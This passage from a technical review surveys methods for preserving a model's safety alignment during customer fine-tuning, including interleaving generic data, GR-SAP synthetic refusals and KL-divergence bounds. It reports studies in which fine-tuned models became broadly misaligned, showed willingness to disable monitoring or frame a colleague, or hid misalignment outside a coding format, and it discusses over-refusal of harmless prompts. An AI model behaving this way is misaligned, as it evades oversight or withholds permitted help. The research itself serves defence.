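Guo, Wu and Yiu did not measure over-refusal or report what share of the 500 anchors was benign, so a provider cannot tell from their results whether that share was large enough to keep the model answering harmless requests.

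## Anchoring on generic instruction data

A provider that does not want to collect harmful requests, or to constrain the model on the customer's own examples, can anchor on ordinary questions and answers, which rarely contradict what the customer wants to teach. Kaczér and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments with such data. They mixed harmless examples into the four narrowly harmful datasets they had used to test the KL penalty. By default they added 5%, or about 270 examples for the customer's 5,400.

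### Four versions of interleaving

The added prompts come from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, which is mostly synthetic. Kaczér and colleagues compared four ways of using it:

- Interleaving adds a random sample of prompts with their stored answers.
- Interleaving+ adds the examples whose stored answers an aligned model predicts much better than misaligned models do.
- Interleaving++ makes the same selection but leaves out refusals.
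- On-policy interleaving takes random prompts and replaces the stored answers with new ones from the aligned model.

Only on-policy interleaving is strictly distribution matching, because the added answers come from the reference model. In the other three versions, the loss is lowest when the fine-tuned model imitates whichever models wrote the stored answers. If every example has equal weight, 5% self-answered data corresponds to λ = 0.05. Each run makes a single pass through the data, so the model has little chance to memorize the answers.

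### Selecting examples by perplexity gap

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. Its logarithm is the average of −ln probability over the tokens, written L here and computed only on the answer. Each candidate example gets the score

s = ( L_mis − L_aligned ) / ( L_aligned + ε )

where L_mis is the average over several deliberately misaligned models. None of these had trained on the dataset under test. To choose examples for the Code runs, for instance, Kaczér and colleagues used models trained on bad legal, medical and security advice. This imitates a provider who has not seen the customer's kind of harmful data before.

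The numerator is the difference between the log-probabilities that the aligned and misaligned models give to an answer, divided by the answer's length. Without that division, the average difference over answers drawn from the aligned model would be the forward KL divergence between the two models. The selection therefore favors text on which misaligned models have drifted furthest, although the stored answers came from other models and give only a rough estimate of the divergence.

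Here is a made-up ranking of three examples, with ε = 0.1:

| Answer | L_aligned | L_mis | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Advice on lending money to a friend | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| An explanation of the tides | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The answer about tides scores low because a misaligned model explains tides almost as well as an aligned one. The refusal and the advice have the same gap, but the refusal scores nearly four times as high. It is a stock phrase that the aligned model predicts easily, which makes the denominator small. The constant ε limits this effect. For a short answer with losses of 0.02 and 0.06, it lowers the score from 2.0 to 0.33.

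Refusals also tend to have a large gap, since misaligned models often answer requests that aligned models refuse. Kaczér and colleagues found many refusals at the top of their ranking, and training on them produced more incoherent answers to general questions. The model probably began to refuse, or partly refuse, questions that needed an ordinary answer. Interleaving++ therefore drops any example whose answer has a word such as "sorry", "apologize" or "cannot" in its first ten words.

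### Results with 5% added data

The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the open-ended questions, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Added data | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 25.29 | 19.75 | 26.25 |
| Random | 0.58 | 2.33 | 4.42 | 1.38 |
| Selected | 0.39 | 2.41 | 3.38 | 2.85 |
| Selected, no refusals | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.48 | 1.26 |
| Random, self-answered | 0.79 | 2.54 | 4.50 | 1.63 |

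The self-answered figures come from the paper's breakdown by amount of data, because the self-answered row of its main table mistakenly shows the results for 20%.

Random examples alone removed between 78% and 95% of the broad misalignment. Interleaving++ removed between 92% and 97%, about as much as the KL penalty on the customer's data. Unlike the penalty, interleaving did not stop the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The share of misaligned answers to questions from the training domain stayed within 2.5 percentage points of ordinary fine-tuning for all four versions of interleaving on all four datasets.

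The model also learned the arithmetic task with swapped operators, which the KL penalty had prevented. Exact-match scores in percent were:

| Added data | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 37.7 |
| Random | 35.9 | 28.5 | 35.1 | 38.2 |
| Selected | 35.5 | 36.7 | 32.5 | 37.4 |
| Selected, no refusals | 37.1 | 36.1 | 32.5 | 38.5 |

The paper has no score for self-answered data on this task, but there is little reason to expect a failure because the added examples don't give competing answers to the customer's questions. On the Faroese questions, the three versions tested scored 40.3% to 42.5%, compared with 41.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K, accuracy was 91.3% with alternating batches of random instruction data and 90.7% without them.

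### Random, selected or self-answered data

Kaczér and colleagues recommend Interleaving++, but the case for it is weaker on their larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. These are averages over the four datasets, again with 5% added data. An answer counts as incoherent if it scores below 50 for coherence (all figures in percent):

| Added data | 7B: misaligned | 7B: incoherent | 32B: misaligned | 32B: incoherent |
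|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 30.3 | 7.7 |
| Random | 2.2 | 18.5 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Selected | 2.3 | 17.0 | 11.3 | 10.5 |
| Selected, no refusals | 1.0 | 13.4 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Random, self-answered | 2.4 | 12.9 | 5.1 | 1.8 |

On the 32B model, Interleaving++ left less misalignment than random data on Code and Medical but more on Legal and Security. Each score comes from one run, so differences of about a point mean little. For example, the 7B model's misalignment on Medical was 4.5% with 5% self-answered data and 4.9% with 20%, although more data should have lowered it.

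The evidence for removing refusals is stronger. Removing them reduced incoherence on every dataset with both models, and on the 32B model it also cut misalignment by more than half on the three advice datasets. Perhaps the refusals took up space that more informative examples could have filled. With 20% added data, which left more room for other examples, the selection that included refusals did about as well as random data on the 32B model.

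The benefit of self-answered data is coherence. On the 32B model, it reduced incoherent answers from 7.7% to 1.8%, and to almost zero when Kaczér and colleagues added 50%. On the 7B model, random stored answers hurt coherence in larger amounts. At 20% added data, incoherence averaged 29.6% with stored answers and 14.5% with self-answered data. This may be partly because answers from another model pull the fine-tuned model towards a different style.

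An incoherent answer cannot count as misaligned, so incoherence could make a defence look better than it is, but the effect here is small. With 20% random data, a third of the 7B model's answers after fine-tuning on Legal were incoherent, and 0.7% of all answers were misaligned, or about 1% of the coherent ones.

Kaczér and colleagues did not combine selection with self-answering. A provider could do both by having the aligned model answer every candidate prompt, then ranking the answers by perplexity gap. The model would still train toward the reference model's answers, but would concentrate on the prompts where misaligned models differ from it most.

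Response length is another reason for caution about such small amounts of data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few aligned examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost at once, but that differences in response length largely explained the effect. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again cycle repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. Kaczér and colleagues report no control for length, so the form of the answers could also explain some of the effect of their 270 examples.

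### Misalignment that returns in familiar contexts

Interleaving may also confine the misalignment to prompts that resemble the customer's data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. The chat prompts came from a public dataset of helpful conversations and GPT-4.1 wrote the answers, so for GPT-4.1 this was a form of on-policy interleaving.

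On the usual open-ended questions, both models looked well aligned. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues then asked the same questions with a system prompt (a standing instruction before the conversation) that told the model to write its answer as a Python string. With only 20% insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. With 90%, the shares were 25.0% and 43.3%.

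The 20% mixture had four harmless examples for every insecure one, far more than the one in twenty that Kaczér and colleagues added. The chat examples probably kept the model's behavior from changing on chat-like prompts, while only the insecure code trained its behavior in a coding format. A fine-tuned model can fit both kinds of data by behaving differently in each format. Results on the standard questions would then overstate the protection, particularly for a customer who always uses the same prompt template in training and in deployment.

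Training on the harmless data after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 chat examples, misalignment with the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, still above the original model's rate of zero.

### Generic anchors and refusal

Like the tests of the KL penalty on the customer's data, all of these experiments measured answers to open-ended questions, not refusal of harmful requests. A literature search found no experiment that computes a KL penalty on generic prompts during fine-tuning and then tests whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

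The closest result is in *em-bad_medical-narrow*, a model card by the Hugging Face user cds-jb. The user fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 7,049 examples of bad medical advice, with and without a KL penalty on a set of harmless general answers. The penalty reduced misaligned answers to eight general questions from 23.8% to 3.8%. On medical versions of the questions, 32.2% of answers were still misaligned, as intended, because the model is for testing tools that look for narrow faults. So a KL penalty on generic prompts alone can reduce broad misalignment without stopping the model from learning from the customer's data. The tests did not include refusal.

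*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) also applies a KL penalty to Qwen3-14B's own answers to generic prompts, but does so while training the model against a dishonesty detector. The penalty is meant to limit the side effects of safety training, so the paper does not test whether generic anchors preserve refusals when a model is fine-tuned on a customer's data.

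The indirect evidence is mixed. Instruction-style data such as Alpaca weakened refusals in most of the runs by Cao and colleagues, so interleaving such data with answers from other models might weaken refusals further.

Self-answered data should be safer in this respect because its average gradient, like that of the KL penalty, is zero at the start of training. This isn't true of Alpaca's stored answers. The argument shows only that self-answered anchors do little harm themselves, and they may still fail to prevent the customer's data from doing harm.

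It is also unclear how well generic anchors preserve behavior on prompts unlike them. Lu and colleagues found that, in the aligned model, the final hidden state of one harmful anchor was at an average squared distance of about 2.5 from those of other harmful requests and 6.8 from those of benign ones. If a penalty mainly affects nearby states, benign anchors are unlikely to protect refusals well. But LwF, with only ordinary mathematics problems as anchors, preserved most refusals after harmless fine-tuning. Distance in the aligned model therefore doesn't by itself determine whether an anchor protects refusals, at least when the customer's data contain nothing harmful.

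The refusal filter in Interleaving++ improves coherence by removing the examples that show the model how to refuse. The best data against emergent misalignment may therefore not be the best for preserving refusals. A provider who wants to preserve them would need a separate set of anchors that includes refusals of harmful requests.

Harmful prompts have been tested directly as anchors. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined a KL penalty on the first answer token of eight harmful requests with training on a fixed refusal. After fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples, attack success on requests for malicious code averaged 23.1% across five models with the defence, compared with 95.1% without it. The defended models fully refused only 2.7% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. A comparable run with eight, or eight hundred, generic prompts would settle much of the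 question about generic anchors.

### Self-reports instead of instruction data

The subject of the harmless examples may matter as well. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (June 2026), Tagade, Zhou and colleagues interleaved self-reports, a model's answers to questions about itself, which they generated with prompts from an earlier dataset about models that claim to be conscious. The harmful effects came from a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, which contains nothing dangerous but still made GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned.

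Tagade and colleagues compared self-reports with benign instruction data at 1 to 33% of the training mixture. They averaged four measures: errors on TruthfulQA, misaligned answers to the open-ended questions, and, in invented workplace scenarios, willingness to disable monitoring and willingness to frame a colleague. Self-reports reduced the average more than benign instruction data did. They also did better than inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts tell the model to be malicious so that it does not learn malice as its default. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

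Tagade and colleagues attribute the effect to the model's sense of its own character, which the harmful training disrupts. After that training, GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent and often false answers to "Who are you?". But the result may also depend on which model wrote the examples. If the original GPT-4.1 wrote the self-reports and other models wrote the instruction answers, only the self-reports matched GPT-4.1's original output distribution. Training on the original GPT-4.1's own answers to the instruction prompts would separate the two explanations.

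The advantage may not extend to other kinds of data. Self-reports and related methods worked less well when Tagade and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code. After that fine-tuning, the model still identified itself correctly in most answers. None of the four measures tests refusal of harmful requests.

The source of the self-reports matters. When Tagade and colleagues trained the original GPT-4.1 on self-reports from the misaligned model, it became slightly more misaligned than a model trained directly on the aesthetic preferences. Self-reports from the original model had no similar effect. A provider should therefore generate such anchors from the aligned model before the customer's job begins, not from a model that someone else has already fine-tuned.

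## Synthetic prompts written by the model itself

In on-policy interleaving, the aligned model writes the answers, but the provider still needs prompts. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) have the model write the prompts too. They reason that the best safety examples to mix into a customer's data would be those used in the original alignment. Developers rarely release those examples, even when they publish the model's weights. GR-SAP stands for Generative Replay for Safety Alignment Preservation. Generative replay is an older idea from continual learning, in which a network produces imitations of its earlier training data and trains on them while learning something new.

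### From a list of topics to a training mixture

The provider starts with 38 topics, such as cybercrime, self-harm and privacy violation. For each topic, the provider tells the model that it has refused a request of that kind, and asks it to repeat the request and explain the refusal. The provider also supplies the first words of the reply, up to an opening quotation mark, so the most natural continuation is a request that the model would refuse. Fang and colleagues sample 512 continuations per topic, or 19,456 in total. They then discard the requests that are most and least predictable to a small language model, along with near-duplicates and requests with little similarity to their topic.

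The aligned model answers each remaining request in a new conversation. Up to this point, the method is ordinary on-policy interleaving with requests about harm. Training on the data therefore minimizes the forward KL, but only roughly, because the sampling settings favour likely tokens.

The next step departs from distribution matching. A safety classifier, WildGuard, checks every answer and flags the unsafe ones, typically less than 10% of the data. For each flagged answer, the code resends the original request with a note that it is harmful and an instruction to refuse it, then replaces the old answer with the new one.

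By default, safety examples make up 10% of the training mixture, which corresponds to λ = 0.11. For GSM8K, that is about 717 examples out of 7,168. Half of them are revised answers if there are enough, a much larger share than in a random sample.

### Comparing sources of safety data

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-following models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless tasks: two sets of mathematics problems, sentence completion, pronoun resolution and medical questions. They compared GR-SAP with two public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. For OLMo2, the only one of the four with public alignment data, they also tested the original safety examples. The harmful score is the percentage of answers that WildGuard flags, over test requests from four datasets. Each figure after fine-tuning is an average over the five tasks, with three runs per task:

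| Added data | OLMo2 | Llama3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.60 | 3.73 | 12.39 | 37.25 |
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
| Aegis | 2.53 | 3.62 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
| BeaverTails | 14.01 | 31.60 | 42.21 | 43.42 |
| Original alignment data | 0.60 | – | – | – |
| GR-SAP | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10.70 | 13.68 |

GR-SAP did better than no added data on every model, and it was the only source to do so apart from the original data on OLMo2. It also left every model safer than before fine-tuning, whereas a perfect match to the reference model would only have kept the pre-fine-tuning score in the first row. On Llama3, GR-SAP lowered the score by 5.70 points, of which preserving the original behaviour can account for at most 2.55. On Mistral, preserving the original behaviour can account for about 8 of the 32 points.

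The OLMo2 result only weakly supports the claim that synthetic data can replace the original alignment data. Harmless fine-tuning raised OLMo2's score by 0.35 points, so there was little damage for either data source to prevent. The comparison would be more informative on a model that loses more of its safety, but the developers of the other three models have not released their alignment data.

Task accuracy usually changed by less than a percentage point. The exception was Mistral, whose accuracy with GR-SAP fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on pronoun resolution and from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions. The pronoun results had a standard deviation of 8.5 points between runs, so one bad run may explain much of the drop on that task.

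### Why BeaverTails made the models less safe

BeaverTails raised Llama3's harmful score fivefold, more likely because of its answers than because its prompts make bad anchors. Fang and colleagues had removed every example labelled unsafe, but an answer labelled safe in BeaverTails is not necessarily a refusal.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *BeaverTails* from questions that people had written to provoke chatbots into harmful answers. They sampled several answers to each question from Alpaca-7B, a model with weak safety alignment, using a high temperature to vary the answers. Annotators judged each question and answer together and marked the pair safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. A direct but harmless answer to a provocative question therefore counts as safe. Several hundred such pairs could teach an aligned model to answer provocative questions instead of declining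 them.

The labels are also noisy, since annotators agreed on them only about 82% of the time. The larger release of the dataset has 333,963 labelled pairs, only 99,734 of them distinct, because several people judged each pair. If Fang and colleagues used that release and filtered it row by row, a pair that one annotator marked safe and two marked unsafe would have entered the training data once.

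BeaverTails prompts have worked well with answers other than the dataset's own. Yi and colleagues took SafeGrad's 100 anchors from an enriched version of the dataset. *Representation Noising* (2024) describes how to build such a version by having Llama-2-7B-Chat write new answers to the unsafe questions and using a classifier to check that the answers are safe.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared the two kinds of answer more directly. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and added small amounts of BeaverTails data. One version used pairs labelled safe, with their original answers. The other used about 3,000 questions whose original answers were unsafe, and replaced those answers with refusals that GPT-4o mini wrote. The refusals gave a lower attack success rate at every sample size. The two versions did not contain the same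 questions, so the answers may not explain the whole difference, but the result makes it unlikely that BeaverTails prompts are useless.

Aegis fits the same pattern. According to *Aegis2.0* (2025), the original answers came from a Mistral model that often complied with harmful requests, so the developers added 5,200 refusals written by a larger model. Those refusals make up 30% of the dataset's 17,368 prompt-and-answer pairs, and a larger share once the unsafe answers are removed. The added refusals may be why Aegis helped three of the four models, though it made OLMo2 less safe. Its effect also varied widely between runs. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama3's harmful score with Aegis averaged 6.9%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points over three runs.

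### Most of the gain on Llama3 came from revision

To see which steps matter, Fang and colleagues trained Llama3 and OLMo2 on data from different stages of the process. These are the average harmful scores, in percent:

| Added data | Llama3 | OLMo2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 0.95 |
| All requests, model's own answers | 5.91 | 0.55 |
| Filtered requests, model's own answers | 5.99 | 0.57 |
| Filtered requests, unsafe answers excluded | 4.99 | 0.55 |
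| Filtered requests, unsafe answers revised | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The model's own unrevised answers are the closest thing here to distribution matching. On Llama3, they lowered the score only from 6.28% to 5.91%, which is less than the usual variation between runs. Filtering the requests didn't help either, and excluding the unsafe answers lowered it by only another percentage point. Revising the unsafe answers brought the score down to 0.58%. Nearly all of GR-SAP's benefit on Llama3 therefore came from correcting the reference model, which distribution matching does not do.

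On OLMo2, the unrevised answers were enough to bring the score down to 0.55%, slightly below its level before fine-tuning. Revision could add little because OLMo2 rarely gave unsafe answers. A provider whose reference model is already very safe could probably skip the revision step.

It is less clear why Llama3's own answers failed to return it even to its original 3.73%. Logit matching on stored prompts did restore an aligned Llama-3-8B in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments. Their penalty compared the two models across the whole vocabulary and had a much larger weight, while each GR-SAP answer is a single sample. A KL penalty on the same synthetic requests would show whether the requests or the weak training signal caused the failure, but Fang and colleagues did not test one.

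Exclusion and revision also differ in two ways. Exclusion drops the requests that the model got wrong, whereas revision keeps them with corrected answers and lets these examples make up as much as half of the safety data. Some of the benefit may come from that extra weight rather than from the corrections. Sampling revised answers at their natural rate would separate the two effects.

The results also depend on one classifier, because WildGuard both chooses the answers to revise and scores the final models. Training could partly teach a model to avoid what WildGuard flags, without making it equally safe by another standard. Fang and colleagues also scored the four original models with Llama-Guard-3-8B, but not the fine-tuned ones. The two classifiers' scores were close except on Mistral, where WildGuard gave 37.3% and Llama-Guard 23.6%.

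### How far a corrected answer lies from the reference model

Excluding and revising both move the training target away from the reference model, and Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) work out by how much in *ThinkSafe*. Their method restores safety in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer and can become less safe when developers train them to reason better. It uses existing prompts, but a frozen copy of the model writes the answers. Harmful prompts are given to that copy with an added instruction to refuse, much as in GR-SAP's revision step, while benign prompts are answered normally. A safety classifier then removes any unsafe answers.

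Suppose the classifier accepts a share α of the reference model's answers to a request. Lee and colleagues prove that the closest distribution to the reference model containing only accepted answers is the reference model's own distribution with the rejected answers removed. Its KL divergence from the reference model, with the new target first, is −ln α. An instruction to refuse usually produces a larger divergence, because it also changes the relative frequencies of the accepted answers.

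For example, suppose a model answers a request with a bare refusal 30% of the time, a refusal with an explanation 30% of the time, and an unsafe answer 40% of the time. Removing the unsafe answers leaves the two refusals at 50% each, at a cost of −ln 0.6 = 0.51 nats. If the instruction instead produces 80% bare refusals and 20% explained ones, the divergence is

0.8 · ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.70 nats.

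The instruction added 0.19 nats, but it produces acceptable answers to requests that the model would otherwise nearly always answer unsafely. Sampling and filtering alone would leave few or no acceptable answers to these requests.

Lee and colleagues found that models trained with the refusal instruction were safer overall than models trained on filtered answers without it. This agrees with the GR-SAP ablation, in which the data closer to the reference model preserved safety less well.

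### Whether revision causes over-refusal

Fang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, but there is some reason to expect it. In one of their examples, Llama3 agrees to describe a murder scene for a crime novel, and they treat this answer as hazardous, though many people would call the request reasonable. Revising such answers teaches the model to refuse borderline prompts. GR-SAP includes no examples chosen to counteract this, though the model may happen to generate some harmless requests. Pham and colleagues found that refusals of harmless XSTest prompts became more common as they added more safety data.

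ThinkSafe offers some reassurance. Lee and colleagues compared it with DirectRefusal, which trains on refusals without any reasoning. For Qwen3-1.7B, the results in percent were:

| Training | HarmBench: harmful answers | XSTest: refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 1.2 |
| DirectRefusal | 38.5 | 61.6 |
| ThinkSafe | 28.7 | 2.0 |

So training a model on refusals it was instructed to write need not make it refuse many more harmless prompts. But ThinkSafe also trains on the model's normal answers to benign prompts, which probably helps, and these runs didn't include a customer task. A provider using GR-SAP could add benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with the aligned model's own answers, and should measure over-refusal either way.

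### Similarity to the original data, and the mixing ratio

For OLMo2, Fang and colleagues could also check how closely the synthetic data resemble the original, using MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when two collections of text are more alike. GR-SAP scored 0.455 for requests and 0.646 for answers. Aegis, BeaverTails and a third public dataset scored 0.25 to 0.32 for requests and 0.22 to 0.27 for answers.

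The high score for answers is not surprising, since OLMo2 learned to answer from the original data. The scores also describe the synthetic data before filtering and revision, not the final training set. Among the public datasets, similarity did not track safety very well. The answers in Aegis were less similar to the original ones than those in BeaverTails (0.219 against 0.265), yet BeaverTails raised OLMo2's harmful score to 14.01% and Aegis raised it to only 2.53%. Whether the answers refuse seems to matter more than whether they resemble the original data. Fang and colleagues care about similarity partly because they use it to support a theoretical bound on how much safety a model loses.

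More synthetic data did not always help. When safety examples rose from 10% to 30% of the mixture, Llama3's harmful score on WildJailbreak requests rose from 0.86% to 8.07% after fine-tuning on GSM8K, and from 0.62% to 4.54% after fine-tuning on the harder mathematics problems. Fang and colleagues suggest that the additional data introduce noise that makes the model worse at distinguishing which requests to refuse.

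Another possibility is that the revised answers ran out. At 30%, a GSM8K mixture needs about 1,075 of them, and fewer than one in ten of the synthetic answers were unsafe before revision. If there were too few, the model's own unrevised answers would have filled the gap and pulled the fine-tuned model back towards the reference model, which had complied with 10.5% of the WildJailbreak requests before fine-tuning. Both scores at 30% are below that level. The number of revised answers in each mixture would show whether this happened. Until someone checks, a provider should not assume that a larger share of synthetic data is safer.

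### Repeated self-distillation

Training on a model's own answers becomes riskier when each new model teaches the next. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studied a procedure in which one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher sees extra text along with the prompt, and the student learns to make the same predictions without that text. The updated model then becomes the teacher for the next round.

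Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-14B initially gave safe answers to all 20 harmful prompts in the training set, and the extra text was harmless. Both models still became steadily more likely to answer harmful requests outside the training set. On SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, compliance rose from 31% to as much as 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. Their scores in mathematics and instruction following did not fall, so tests of general ability would not have revealed the change. Some sets of benign prompts also led to misalignment, although randomly generated benign prompts on their own did not.

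Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the extra text slightly shifts the teacher's first few tokens, and that each round amplifies the shift. Two control experiments support the idea that the repetition causes compliance to rise. Compliance did not rise when they kept the original model as the teacher throughout, and it fell slightly after ordinary fine-tuning on the original model's safe answers.

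GR-SAP is much closer to these controls than to the recursive procedure. A frozen aligned model writes all the anchors before the customer's job begins, so no later model influences them. The only extra text is the instruction to refuse during revision, and a similar instruction did not cause misalignment even in the recursive experiments. The risk would be greater if a provider fine-tuned the same model for several jobs and had each new version write the next job's anchors. Nobody has tested whether this would cause the same drift without the extra text, but the possibility is another reason to generate anchors from the original aligned model.

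## How far matching carries over to harmful requests outside the anchor set

A provider matches the fine-tuned model to the safety-aligned model on anchor prompts to protect against harmful requests outside the anchor set. The mathematical guarantees for those requests are very weak, but the experimental results are much better, which suggests that some property of these models extends the protection from a few requests to many.

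### Guarantees for proxy safety data

In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) analyse a provider who lacks the original alignment data and trains on proxy data instead. Let D_s be the distribution of requests in the original data, and μ_s the distribution of correct answers to each request. The proxy data has its own request distribution D̂ and answer distribution μ̂. The training loss is the customer's cross-entropy plus λ times the cross-entropy on the proxy data, as in interleaving. The safety gap G_s is the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from μ_s, averaged over requests from D_s.

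For a model that minimizes this loss, they prove that

G_s = O(1/λ) + O( TV(D̂, D_s) ) + O( average TV(μ_s, μ̂) ) + O( average KL(μ_s‖μ̂) )

where O(·) means "at most a constant times". TV is the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. In the running example, where the probability of a refusal falls from 0.95 to 0.60, it is 0.35. The safety gap is small if λ is large and the proxy's requests and answers both resemble the original ones.

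A companion theorem limits the loss on the customer's task:

G_f ≤ λ · Σ D̂(x) · KL( μ̂(·|x) ‖ μ_f(·|x) )

Here μ_f is the distribution of the customer's answers, and the sum covers only requests that occur in both the proxy data and the customer's data. Chen, Shen and colleagues call this "context overlap". An upload with harmful answers to the anchor requests would make the sum large. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, by Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, also studies the similarity between alignment data and fine-tuning data as a factor in the loss of refusals.

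Both theorems assume that a constant C limits the size of every answer's log-probability, and that the model can reproduce the target distributions. The proof about the task requires a single model that gives the customer's answers to the customer's prompts and the proxy answers to everything else. Such a model can treat every prompt separately. It would then lose no task performance if the two datasets shared no prompts, but nothing would make it apply what it learned on one harmful request to another. Real models do apply what they learn on one prompt to others, and they can lose task performance even when the datasets share no prompts. DER, for example, reduced accuracy on GSM8K although its buffer contained no mathematics problems.

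The constants in the proof also make the bound too loose to guarantee anything at the usual settings. Its first term is 2C/λ and its second is 4C · TV(D̂, D_s), but the gap cannot exceed C. The first term alone is twice the largest possible gap at λ = 1, and 18 times that gap at GR-SAP's default of λ = 0.11. The theorem still shows which quantities a provider should try to improve.

The experiments support the theorem's direction. Chen, Shen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a general instruction dataset that stood in for safety data, and then fine-tuned it with different proxies. Orca left the smallest gap, followed by Alpaca prompts with GPT-4 answers and then the same prompts with an older model's answers. GPT-4 also wrote Orca's answers, so similar answers helped. None of these datasets consists of harmful requests, so the experiments don't show how refusals carry over.

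Fang and colleagues build two theorems on this work to justify GR-SAP's synthetic data. Write C_s and Ĉ for the joint distributions of requests and answers in the original and synthetic data, and P for the aligned model. Their first theorem is

KL(C_s‖Ĉ) = KL(D_s‖D̂) + average KL( μ_s(·|x) ‖ P(·|x) )

The first term measures how far the synthetic requests differ from the original ones, and the second how far the aligned model's answers differ from those it learned from. Their second theorem is the bound on G_s with P in place of μ̂. To connect the two, they use Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation in terms of KL:

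TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P‖Q) / 2 )

In the running example, the KL of 0.33 nats gives a limit of 0.41, and the true distance is 0.35.

Fang and colleagues argue that both terms in the bound are small, but they do not measure either one. Their similarity score of 0.455 for requests is not a KL divergence or a total variation distance, so it cannot be used in the bound. The theorems also cover only the model's own answers, whereas most of GR-SAP's benefit on Llama3 came from revising those answers.

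### From divergence to failure rates

Pinsker's inequality is more useful for bounding how often the fine-tuned model could fail. Suppose the average KL divergence between the two models' answers is 0.02 nats over requests from the anchor source. The average total variation is then at most √(0.02/2) = 0.10, so the average probability of any kind of answer, including a harmful one, changes by at most 10 percentage points. If the reference model complies with 1% of these requests, the fine-tuned model complies with at most 11%.

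The 0.02 nats must refer to whole answers. The KL for an answer is the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens, so an average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 100 tokens. Pinsker's limit is then 1, which holds for any two models. A provider that sees a per-token average of 0.02 in its training logs could easily mistake it for the whole-answer figure.

Moving to a different source of requests adds another term:

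failure rate on test requests ≤ failure rate on anchor requests + TV(anchor requests, test requests)

If the model fails on 1% of requests from the anchor source, and the total variation distance between that source and the test requests is 0.3, the guarantee is that it fails on at most 31% of test requests. This worst case could occur if 30% of the test requests were ones the anchor source never produces and the model failed on all of them.

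Nobody can compute the total variation distance between two sources of text exactly, but a classifier can give a lower bound. If it sorts an equal mixture of anchor and test requests with accuracy a, the distance is at least 2a − 1, so 65% accuracy implies a distance of at least 0.3. A good classifier could probably tell WildJailbreak requests from HarmBench requests much more reliably than that. At 95% accuracy, the distance would be at least 0.9, which would make the guarantee worthless.

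The failure rate on the anchor source is also uncertain. A model that refuses all 100 fresh requests from that source could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, because a model that fails 3% of the time has a 5% chance of refusing all 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the total variation distance between the anchor source and other harmful requests is 0.3, the upper limit on the failure rate for those other requests rises to 33%.

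A low penalty on the anchors used in training is weaker evidence than any of this, because training directly minimizes that penalty. A model could reach a penalty of zero by memorizing the aligned model's output distributions for ten anchors and still comply with every other harmful request. A provider should therefore hold back some requests from the anchor source and test the model on those.

### Where the anchors and test requests came from

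Experiments can show carry-over that the bounds cannot guarantee, but how much they show depends on how different the test requests are from the anchor prompts. The table lists the main tests of refusal, including a multilingual test of SafeGrad in *Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026).

| Study | Anchors | Test requests | Harmful data in upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same source** | | | |
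| Yi and colleagues | BeaverTails | BeaverTails | BeaverTails |
| Lu and colleagues | BeaverTails | BeaverTails | BeaverTails |
| Nikkumbh and colleagues | MultiJail | MultiJail | None |
| **Different sources** | | | |
| Alssum and colleagues, DER | WildJailbreak | Three other collections | None or BeaverTails |
| Alssum and colleagues, LwF | Customer's task data | Three other collections | None or BeaverTails |
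| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | WildJailbreak | HarmBench, AdvBench, JailbreakBench, OR-Bench-toxic | None |
| Guo, Wu and Yiu | BeaverTails | HarmBench | None |
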